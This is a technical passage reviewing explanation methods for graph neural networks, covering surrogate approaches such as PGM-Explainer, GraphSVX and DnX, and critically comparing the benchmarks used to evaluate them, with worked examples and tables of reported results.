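With n = 800 samples, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.3 to be worth including. Unlike a linear surrogate, the result can show that one node matters only in combination with another. In Vu and Thai's example, the probability that a node keeps its predicted role is 47.2% when nothing is known about its neighbours, and 65.8% when the state of one of them is known.

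The explanation contains nodes and their dependencies but no scores for edges. Its arrows represent only statistical dependence, though they are easy to misread as edges of the original graph. Their direction can also be arbitrary, because different arrow patterns can fit the data equally well.

Replacing features with their average has no effect when all nodes have the same features, so on BA-Shapes this procedure would never change a prediction. Vu and Thai nevertheless report high accuracy on synthetic graphs of this kind. Either the features varied in their version of the graphs, or their software altered the features in another way.

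Across six synthetic datasets, 87.8% to 96.5% of the nodes PGM-Explainer selected belonged to the correct structure. Its lead was largest on a dataset that Vu and Thai designed so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. It scored 95.3% there, compared with 74.1% for a version of SHAP and 61.2% for GNNExplainer. In a separate test, ten people rated explanations for 48 graphs of handwritten digits and preferred PGM-Explainer to SHAP and a gradient method. Such ratings measure how plausible an explanation looks rather than whether it identifies what the network used.

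Vu and Thai also used two networks of Bitcoin traders who rate one another's trustworthiness. An account in an explanation counted as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. On the Bitcoin-Alpha data, the precision of the top three accounts was 87.3% for PGM-Explainer and 37.5% for GNNExplainer. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, found that this evaluation considered only direct neighbours as candidates, although the graph neural network had three layers and could use information from three steps away. When they included all nodes within three steps, PGM-Explainer's precision fell to 67.0%. GNNExplainer scored 86.3% in their run with direct neighbours and 80.1% with the wider set, so they did not reproduce the large gap in the original comparison.

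### Removing nodes

GraphSVX (Duval and Malliaros) extends KernelSHAP to graphs. It scores the nodes around the target and the target's own features together. It switches off a node by removing all its edges, and a feature by replacing the target's value with the dataset average. It then fits a linear regression to the network's outputs, using the Shapley weights.

In the path example, C's output is 5 with A and B both on, 2 with only B, and 1 with only A or neither. The Shapley values are therefore

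A: ½ · [(1 − 1) + (5 − 2)] = 1.5

B: ½ · [(2 − 1) + (5 − 1)] = 2.5

C's own feature accounts for the remaining 1 if its average value is zero. B now has the highest score, but relevance propagation gave it none.

But GraphSVX makes a correction that changes this result. When A is on and B is off, A has no route to C, so the method restores a shortest path between them and gives the nodes on that path average features. If the average is zero, the output with only A on becomes 5 instead of 1, and the scores change to 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B. This shifts credit from connecting nodes to distant ones. Duval and Malliaros report that the correction improved performance by 19% on average on two tree-shaped benchmarks and made no difference on BA-Shapes, where most of the relevant nodes are direct neighbours.

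Ten nodes and ten features have more than a million on/off combinations. GraphSVX reduces this to 2,048 by varying the features with all nodes off, and the nodes with all features on. For larger problems, it samples from these combinations, starting with the most heavily weighted.

With this sampling, GraphSVX found 99% of the correct nodes on BA-Shapes and 93% to 97% on three similar datasets. More samples should bring its scores closer to the exact Shapley values, but they did not always improve accuracy. On the Tree-Cycles benchmark, accuracy rose from 83% with 500 samples to 95% with 1,500, then fell to 88% with 3,000. It was 87% when Duval and Malliaros sampled nearly every combination of nodes and features.

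*Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) combines node removal with GraphLIME's surrogate by running HSIC Lasso on altered graphs, with nodes in place of features. *QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, October 2025) applies the idea to quantum graph networks. These networks represent each node by a quantum bit and obtain their output by measurement, so the same graph can give different results. QGraphLIME therefore measures each altered graph repeatedly and fits many surrogates. It reports how often each node ranks near the top and how much its score varies.

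Jena and colleagues also derive how many surrogates are enough. To estimate the distribution of a surrogate's result to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, one needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 185 surrogates. The formula assumes that the surrogates are independent and covers only the variation between them, so all 185 could still misrepresent the network in the same way.

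In their first test, the network had to distinguish rings of nodes from wheels, which also have a hub in the middle. QGraphLIME always ranked the hub first, while random scores did so 10% of the time. On graphs with two hubs, QGraphLIME ranked both in the top two 90% of the time. But the network may not have relied on the hub, even though the hub distinguishes wheels from rings. After Jena and colleagues removed the top-ranked nodes from the wheels, the agreement between the network's new and original predictions was still 0.96 to 0.98, whereas a good explanation should give a low value.

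Jena and colleagues also replaced HSIC Lasso with logistic regression, a linear surrogate. They report clear benefits from the nonlinear version, which supports Huang and colleagues' argument that linear surrogates are too simple for graph networks. However, the graphs had at most 16 nodes, because an ordinary computer cannot simulate many quantum bits. They also found that the results were sensitive to how they altered the graphs.

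### A second graph network as the surrogate

A surrogate that is a graph network can represent structure directly. *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) samples subgraphs by starting at the target node and working outwards, keeping each edge it reaches with a fixed probability. Every sample is therefore connected and contains the target, and nearby nodes appear more often than distant ones. RelEx runs the original model on these samples and trains a small graph network g to reproduce the model's outputs.

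But this surrogate is no easier to read than the original. RelEx therefore needs a second step, which learns a mask M with one number per edge:

minimise loss(predicted class, g(A ⊙ M)) + penalty on the size of M

Here A is the adjacency matrix, and A ⊙ M multiplies each edge by its mask value. The edges with high values form the explanation. Because RelEx needs only the original model's outputs, it also works for models without usable gradients.

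The errors of the two steps can add up. Suppose the surrogate returns a probability of 0.9 for a small subgraph where the original model would return 0.5. The mask search would accept this subgraph because it never runs the original model. In one version of RelEx, mask values lie between 0 and 1, but the surrogate was trained only on whole edges, so its outputs on fractional edges need not match the original model's.

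Zhang and colleagues measured how well the edge scores separated the correct edges from the others, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a graph network trained on trees with attached grids, the two versions of RelEx scored 0.587 and 0.547, and GNNExplainer scored 0.567, all close to chance. RelEx did better on a model built from logical rules, with 0.708 and 0.628. The experiments evaluated only the final explanations, so they do not show how much of the error came from each step.

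Pereira and colleagues avoid the second approximation by using a surrogate that is simple enough to divide up exactly. Their method, Distill n' Explain (DnX), trains a graph network without activation functions:

class probabilities = softmax(Ã^L · X · Θ)

X contains the node features, Θ is a single matrix of weights, and Ã is the scaled adjacency matrix with self-loops. Raising Ã to the power L combines information from up to L steps away. Training adjusts Θ so that the surrogate's probabilities match those of the original network at every node. The same surrogate explains all the nodes. DnX needs no altered graphs, so the user does not have to define a neighbourhood, but the surrogate is no longer local.

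The faster version, FastDnX, uses the fact that the surrogate's logits are a sum over nodes. Node j contributes Ã^L_ij·X_j·Θ to the logits Z_i of target i, and its score is

score of j = (Ã^L_ij · X_j · Θ) · (Z_i − b)

where b is the bias and the product sums over the classes. This is a decomposition method applied to a surrogate. The path example is already linear, with contributions of 3, 0 and 2 and a total of 5, so the scores are 15, 0 and 10. They have the same proportions as the relevance scores, and B gets zero again.

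The slower version searches for non-negative node weights that sum to 1 and change the logits as little as possible when they multiply the node features. With weights a, b and c for the three nodes, it minimises (3a + 2c − 5)². The solution is a = 1, so C scores zero even though it supplies 2 of the 5 units. With several classes, the weights must match several logits at once, which can spread them over more nodes.

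Pereira and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the original network's output can change when the graph is reduced to what the explanation highlights. The limit includes a term 2α, where α is the surrogate's largest error, counted once for the full graph and once for the reduced graph. DnX trains the surrogate only on the full graph, so a good fit there does not guarantee a small α.

The next table shows their results for a three-layer graph convolutional network. The second column gives the percentage of nodes for which the surrogate and the network predict the same class. The other columns give the percentage of correct nodes that each method found.

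| Dataset | Surrogate agreement | PGM-Explainer | DnX | FastDnX | Adjacency matrix only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 94.2 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| BA-Community | 86.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 98.1 |
| BA-Grids | 99.9 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 95.9 |
| Tree-Grids | 98.0 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 90.4 |
| BA-Bottle | 98.5 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

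The last column shows results for a method that ranks nodes by their entries in Ã³ without using the trained network. This method has the best result on every dataset, so high accuracy here is weak evidence that a surrogate describes the network. On BA-Community, the surrogate misclassified 13% of the nodes, but FastDnX still found 95% of the nodes in the correct explanations. Pereira and colleagues explain that the surrogate only had to distinguish nodes in the attached structures from the rest.

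On Bitcoin-Alpha, with candidates up to three steps away, the precision of DnX's top three accounts was 95.8%, compared with 67.0% for PGM-Explainer. Training the surrogates took 3 to 32 seconds, after which FastDnX explained predictions on the Bitcoin data more than 40,000 times as fast as PGM-Explainer. Pereira and colleagues do not expect the method to work well for graph classification without changes, because simple linear graph networks perform poorly on such tasks.

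### A test on plant–pollinator networks

In *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025) used GraphSVX to study ecological data from Spipoll, a French programme in which volunteers photograph the insects that visit a flower over 20 minutes. The volunteers have recorded about 500,000 interactions since 2010. Anakok and colleagues trained a graph network to predict which insects appear in which session, and wanted to know how climate and land use affect the average probability of a connection.

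Before using the real data, they simulated networks in which they knew the effect of each variable. They compared GraphSVX with other methods, including a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input. The AUC measures how well the size of the scores separated real effects from noise, and the other columns show how many of the negative effects received a negative score.

| Simulation | GraphSVX: AUC | GraphSVX: negative effects | Gradient: AUC | Gradient: negative effects |
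|---|---|---|---|---|
| One effect per variable, 50 noise variables | 0.997 | 0% | 0.879 | 100% |
| Opposite effects in two groups | 0.546 | 53% | 0.267 | 84% |
| Volunteer sampling, one effect per variable | 0.805 | 34% | 0.155 | 67% |
| Volunteer sampling, effects differ among 83 plants | 0.499 | 38% | 0.530 | 70% |

In the first simulation, GraphSVX identified the relevant variables almost perfectly but gave every negative effect a positive score, probably because it turns a variable "off" by setting it to its mean. Suppose a variable is 1 in half of the sessions and −1 in the other half, and a session has 4 connections when the variable is 0. If the variable doubles the number of connections at 1 and halves it at −1, the sessions have 8 and 2 connections, or 5 on average. If the effect is reversed, they have 2 and 8, and the average is still 5. Setting the variable to its mean of 0 gives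 every session 4 connections, so the score is +1 in both cases. The gradient keeps the sign because it measures how the output changes when the variable increases slightly.

On the real Spipoll data, the analysis suggested that land use may affect how connected the network is. Some estimates changed when Anakok and colleagues corrected for differences in how volunteers collect data. In the last simulation in the table, which is among the closest to these data, GraphSVX separated real effects from noise no better than chance. Its scores alone are therefore weak evidence about which land uses matter for which plants.

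## How well graph explanations hold up under measurement

Anakok and colleagues could check GraphSVX because they had simulated the effects it was supposed to find. Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained network, so researchers usually rely on one of two tests. They either insert a known pattern into artificial graphs and measure how much of it an explanation recovers, or remove the parts that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, which is called deletion fidelity. Both tests have serious faults, and a method that does well on one may do badly on the other.

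### Recovering a planted pattern

In BA-Shapes, the benchmark with five-node houses attached to a random graph, the expected explanation for a node in a house is the whole house. This makes scoring simple, but a network may find the right label without using the whole house. It might identify the top of a roof by the triangle there and ignore the two nodes at the base. An explanation that left out the base would describe this network correctly but score lower. According to *Probing GNN Explainers*, Faber and colleagues pointed out such mismatches in 2021 and introduced three benchmarks to reduce them.

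In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023) attached stars (a hub joined to several other nodes) to random graphs. They trained networks to tell whether a graph had one star, two stars, or three or four. The networks classified about 99% of the graphs correctly. When the researchers ran them on the stars without the random graph, every network predicted "three or four" every time, even for a single star.

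The planted stars alone were therefore not enough to produce the networks' predictions, although an explanation that highlighted exactly those stars would have received a perfect score. However, no training graph consisted of bare stars, so the networks may have failed only because the input was so unusual.

A network can also learn to recognise just one of the classes. In another dataset from the same study, graphs in one class contain either a grid or a house, and graphs in the other contain both. A network can solve this task by looking for the combination and choosing the first class whenever it is missing. Explanations that recovered more of the patterns had higher fidelity for graphs with both patterns, but lower fidelity for graphs with only one. Longa and colleagues attribute this to "lazy" networks. If a network predicts a class only because evidence for the other class is absent,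 no part of the graph correctly explains the prediction.

Some benchmarks are also too easy. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) included personalised PageRank, which scores edges by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them. PageRank never uses the trained network, yet it recovered the planted patterns more accurately than any explanation method. Pereira and colleagues' ranking based on the adjacency matrix alone had the same success. On such data, high accuracy may show only that the important nodes are close to the target.

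### Removing what an explanation highlights

Deletion fidelity does not require a planted answer. Amara and colleagues pair it with a test that keeps only the highlighted part, and define both for node classification:

necessity = share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed

sufficiency = share of predictions that stay the same when only the explanation is kept

An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a user account has two suspicious contacts, either of which is enough for a network to predict fraud. An explanation that highlights only one of them is sufficient, because the network still predicts fraud from that contact alone, but it is not necessary, because the network makes the same prediction from the other contact if the first is removed.

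Amara and colleagues combine the necessity and sufficiency shares, a and b, into their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). A necessity of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.9 give 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55, so a good result on one test cannot make up for a poor result on the other.

A comparison of twelve methods on ten real datasets used explanations of ten edges. Most methods found sufficient explanations, but only three reached a necessity above 0.6 in any setting. One of the three simply gave higher scores to edges closer to the target. The plain gradient had the best combined score overall, although its accuracy on the planted patterns had been among the lowest. The twelve methods included one surrogate method, PGM-Explainer, and no decomposition method.

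The methods' ranking changed again on a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, where GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining correctly detected fraud. Amara and colleagues suggest that it benefited from scoring edges and node features separately. They also found that most methods did worse at explaining a network's wrong predictions, so a benchmark's result depends partly on the network's accuracy.

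The main fault of these tests is that they run the network on inputs unlike those it was trained on, a problem they share with LIME's samples and blurred photographs. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a molecule loses half of its bonds, the explanation may have found the evidence the network used, or the network may have reacted to an unfamiliar input. Keeping only the explanation often makes this problem worse, because so little of the graph remains.

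*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) lists several proposed corrections. GInX-Eval retrains the network on the altered graphs so that it becomes familiar with them. Robust Fidelity removes a random selection of the highlighted edges instead of all of them, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network before the test.

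The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network. If two patterns in each graph reveal the class and the original network used only the first, a retrained network can learn to use the second. Its accuracy then stays high after the first pattern is removed, so a correct explanation of the original network looks worthless. Random removal leaves the network unchanged, but removing a small selection of edges may have little effect when the remaining edges carry the same information.

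### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

"Removing an edge" can also mean either deleting it from the graph and letting the network recalculate everything that depends on the graph's structure, or leaving it in place and setting the message it carries to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues show when the two give the same result.

Suppose a node receives messages of 9, 6 and 3 and divides their sum by its number of neighbours. Its output is 18/3 = 6. Deleting an edge reduces the number of neighbours to two, while silencing its message leaves it at three:

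| Message removed | Output after deleting the edge | Output after silencing the message |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5 |

Deleting the edge that carries the 3 raises the output, but silencing the same edge lowers it. The edge therefore looks like evidence against the output under deletion and evidence for it under silencing. The results differ because deletion raises the weight of each remaining message from 1/3 to 1/2. If the node added up its messages instead of averaging them, both tests would lower the output by the same amount.

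Attention has the same effect. In the earlier two-token example, hiding the second token raised the output, but silencing its value would lower the output.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two tests agree for every set of edges if each layer meets two conditions. Adding a zero message must not change the combined message, and a message's weight must not depend on which other edges exist. Graph isomorphism networks (GINs) meet both conditions when they sum the neighbours' states. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) fail the second because they scale messages by the number of neighbours, and graph attention networks fail it because the softmax makes each weight depend on the other edges. Taking a mean fails the first because a zero message still counts towards the number of messages.

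They then tested whether the choice between deletion and silencing affects comparisons between explanations. They ranked edges using integrated gradients, with a gate on each edge that moves from 0 to 1. Placing the gate before the network calculates the message weights gives a ranking based on deletion, and placing it afterwards gives one based on silencing. They removed up to half of the edges in each ranking's order, once by deletion and once by silencing, and calculated the area under the curve of the logit drop.

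The experiment covered nine graph classification datasets and 22 combinations of dataset and network type, with 40 trained networks per combination. In all nine combinations with GINs, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001. Of the other 13, two had networks that were barely better than guessing, which left 11 to compare, and the table shows six of these. A positive number means a ranking did better than the other in the test that matched how that ranking was made.

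| Dataset and network | Lead of the deletion ranking when edges are deleted | Lead of the silencing ranking when messages are silenced |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

If both tests measured the same gap between the rankings, the two numbers in a row would sum to zero. In 10 of the 11 combinations the sum was clearly above zero, so the result of the comparison depended on the test. In nine of those, each ranking outperformed the other on its own test. On Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking did better on both tests, but by a much smaller margin when edges were deleted. The exception was BA-2Motifs, where the sum was −0.26 and the confidence interval included zero.

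The results also depended on details that papers often leave out. An undirected edge carries messages in both directions, and the researchers had ranked the two directions separately. When they ranked and removed both directions together, the sum was positive in all 11 combinations. Measuring the target class's lead over the other classes instead of its logit reduced the number of combinations with a positive sum from 10 to nine.

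A second experiment scored GNNExplainer's usual rankings under both tests. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, but not always in the same direction. The versions of GNNExplainer built for deletion and for silencing each beat the other on its own test in only four combinations. GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings when restarted on the same graph, so these results are less certain than those for integrated gradients.

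Di Mauro and colleagues did not test a decomposition or surrogate method, but part of their result applies to both kinds of method. The conditions under which the two tests agree concern the network, so any ranking of edges gets the same score on both tests for a GIN that sums its messages. For a GCN or an attention network, the two scores can differ whichever method produced the ranking.

The methods also differ in which kind of removal they resemble. Schwarzenberg and colleagues' version of LRP and GNN-LRP's rule for GCNs both treat the entries of the scaled adjacency matrix as fixed weights. Their relevance scores are therefore closer to silencing messages than to deleting edges, and a test that deletes edges and rescales the rest includes an effect that these scores omit. GraphSVX deletes a node's edges when it collects samples. PGM-Explainer and GraphLIME do not change the edges, so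 the distinction applies only when someone tests their explanations by removing edges. No experiment here shows how much the distinction matters in practice for these methods.

### Relevance propagation compared with gradient × input

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight explanation methods, including LRP, on five datasets. Each dataset had one node task and one edge task, such as predicting whether a citation links two papers. The study used two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks and produced about two million explanations.

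Their main score, called *pertinence*, compares each explanation with random rankings. They remove edges one at a time in the order the explanation gives, record the network's output after each removal, and then do the same in a random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explanation's order gives the lower output, averaged over many random orders. Suppose the outputs after four removals are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in the explanation's order and 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 in a random one. The explanation's order gives the lower output at three of the four steps, so it scores 0.75 against this random order.

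The comparison stops when the prediction changes or after 100 removals. For node features, the test replaces values with those of a typical example from another class instead of removing them. In regression tasks, which have no classes, the replacements come from examples with clearly higher or lower predictions.

Without ties, a random ranking should be ahead of another random ranking half of the time, which gives a baseline of 0.5. Ties count against the explanation, as at the second step above, so if 20% of the steps are ties, a random ranking scores only 0.4 on average. A score slightly below 0.5 does not prove that a ranking is worse than chance. The score also ignores the size of the difference, so an explanation can get 1.00 by being slightly ahead at every step.

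In the table, the first number in each cell is for node features and the second is for edges.

| Task | LRP | Gradient × input | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.54 |
| Node regression | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Edge classification | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.54 |
| Edge regression | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

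LRP scored lower than gradient × input in every cell. In edge classification, changing features in LRP's order took an average of 73 changes to alter a prediction, compared with 29 in the order given by gradient × input. Neither method had an advantage in speed or stability, since both took hundredths of a second and always returned the same scores for the same input.

This is surprising, because the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network. The gap must come from a different propagation rule or from the way the software handled other parts of the network, such as attention. Nerini and colleagues do not specify the rule. They suggest that gradient methods succeed because these methods have access to the network's weights, but LRP has the same access.

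LRP may have done poorly on the edge tasks because most of the networks made predictions about an edge by multiplying the final states of the two nodes it joins, and the ordinary LRP rules do not cover products of two activations. The results are therefore evidence against the version of LRP used in this benchmark, but they do not show how well a carefully chosen combination of rules would do.

The edge scores are also limited because the test deletes edges from GCNs and attention networks, the two types for which Di Mauro and colleagues found that deleting an edge and silencing its messages have different effects. Silencing the messages might have changed the gap between the methods.

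The benchmark included only methods that explain both nodes and edges in classification and regression, return scores for features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These criteria excluded GNN-LRP, GraphLIME and DEGREE, and left no surrogate method in the comparison. The advice to use gradient × input by default therefore applies only among the eight methods tested.

### Surrogate methods compared with random explanations

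*Probing GNN Explainers* included two surrogate methods, GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer. It kept the top 25% of the features or edges in each explanation, masked the rest, and measured how much the network's class probabilities changed, averaged over the explained node and slightly altered copies of it. This measure, *unfaithfulness*, tests sufficiency, and lower values are better.

The study also used two random baselines, one that selects node features and one that selects edges. GraphLIME selects features, so random features are the fairer comparison for it. PGM-Explainer selects nodes, which the study counts as structural explanations, so random edges are the closer match.

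| Dataset | GraphLIME | Random features | PGM-Explainer | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.049 |
| Recidivism | 0.191 | 0.312 | 0.128 | 0.040 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.283 | 0.020 |
| Cora | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PubMed | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.260 | 0.529 | 0.413 | 0.431 |
| MUTAG | – | 0.105 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

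GraphLIME did better than random features on all eight node classification datasets, including two not shown here, but on four of them the difference was only 0.001 or 0.002. Every value for features on those four was close to zero, which means that even a random quarter of the node's features was enough to preserve the prediction. The test cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones there. The results on the three credit and bail datasets and on Ogbn-arxiv are more informative, and they clearly favour GraphLIME.

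PGM-Explainer did worse than random edges on seven of nine datasets, equalled them on one and did slightly better on Ogbn-arxiv. On the credit defaulter data, its unfaithfulness was 14 times that of random edges. In Vu and Thai's own experiments, however, it was highly accurate on planted patterns.

In the paper's tables, random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness only on Recidivism and MUTAG, although the text reports this for most datasets. GraphMASK, which learns which messages a network doesn't need, was best on German credit and credit defaulter, and GraphLIME was best on the other five node classification datasets. Random edges still beat many established methods, which is a poor result for those methods.

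*Probing GNN Explainers* also derives upper limits on unfaithfulness. For GraphLIME, the limit is the size of the features the explanation leaves out, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's weights. The same argument works for any selection of features, including a random one, so the limit does not show that GraphLIME chooses features well.

Small changes to a graph's edges or node features can alter the explanations that many methods produce. The study rates surrogate methods as the most reliable overall, largely because their explanations changed less. But an explanation can also be stable because it ignores what the network does, so PGM-Explainer's stability does not make up for performing worse than randomly chosen edges.

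These experiments mainly used one type of network, GraphSAGE, for node classification. Longa and colleagues compared eight types of network and ten explanation methods, with PGM-Explainer again the only surrogate. They left out decomposition methods because they could not find a working, ready-to-use implementation. PGM-Explainer did not rank first on any of their four graph classification datasets, either in recovering the planted pattern or in fidelity.

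The results depended a lot on the type of network. GINs were the hardest to explain by both measures in graph classification, but their explanations had the highest fidelity in node classification. GraphSAGE's explanations in node classification matched the planted patterns best but had the lowest fidelity. A method's score on one type of network is therefore a weak predictor of its score on another.

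The way Longa and colleagues summarised their results also hides some failures. For each pair of network and method, they kept only the class with the best score before ranking the pairs, so a method that explained one class well and another badly could still rank highly. They also converted edge scores into node scores by averaging the scores of the edges at each node, which loses some of the information that edge-scoring methods provide.

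### Training new networks on the explanations

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a test in February 2026 that removes nothing from the graph. It uses explanations to train a new network and then checks how well that network works on data unlike its training data. During training, a penalty discourages the network from responding to nodes that the explanation considers irrelevant. The score is the relative gain over a network trained without this guidance:

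score = (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%

If the ordinary network gets 70% on the new data and the guided one gets 77%, the explanation method scores 10%, the relative improvement. The idea is that the real causes of a label should stay useful when other conditions change, while accidental correlations may not.

Zhang and colleagues created such changes by dividing each dataset into four parts according to a property such as molecular weight. They trained on one part and tested on the other three. The study covered two artificial datasets, two sets of molecules, four types of network and eight explanation methods, for a total of 11,200 trained models.

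This approach avoids the strange inputs that deletion creates, but it measures how well an explanation helps a new network predict rather than how faithfully it describes the original one. Suppose a network predicts that molecules are toxic because they contain a harmless group of atoms that happened to be common among the toxic training examples. A faithful explanation would highlight that group. A new network guided by the explanation would also rely on the group and fail on other molecules, so the explanation would get a low score. An explanation that highlighted the truly toxic group would score well, even though the original network didn't rely on it. The test therefore suits a chemist who wants to learn about molecules better than an auditor who needs to find out whether a network relies on a shortcut.
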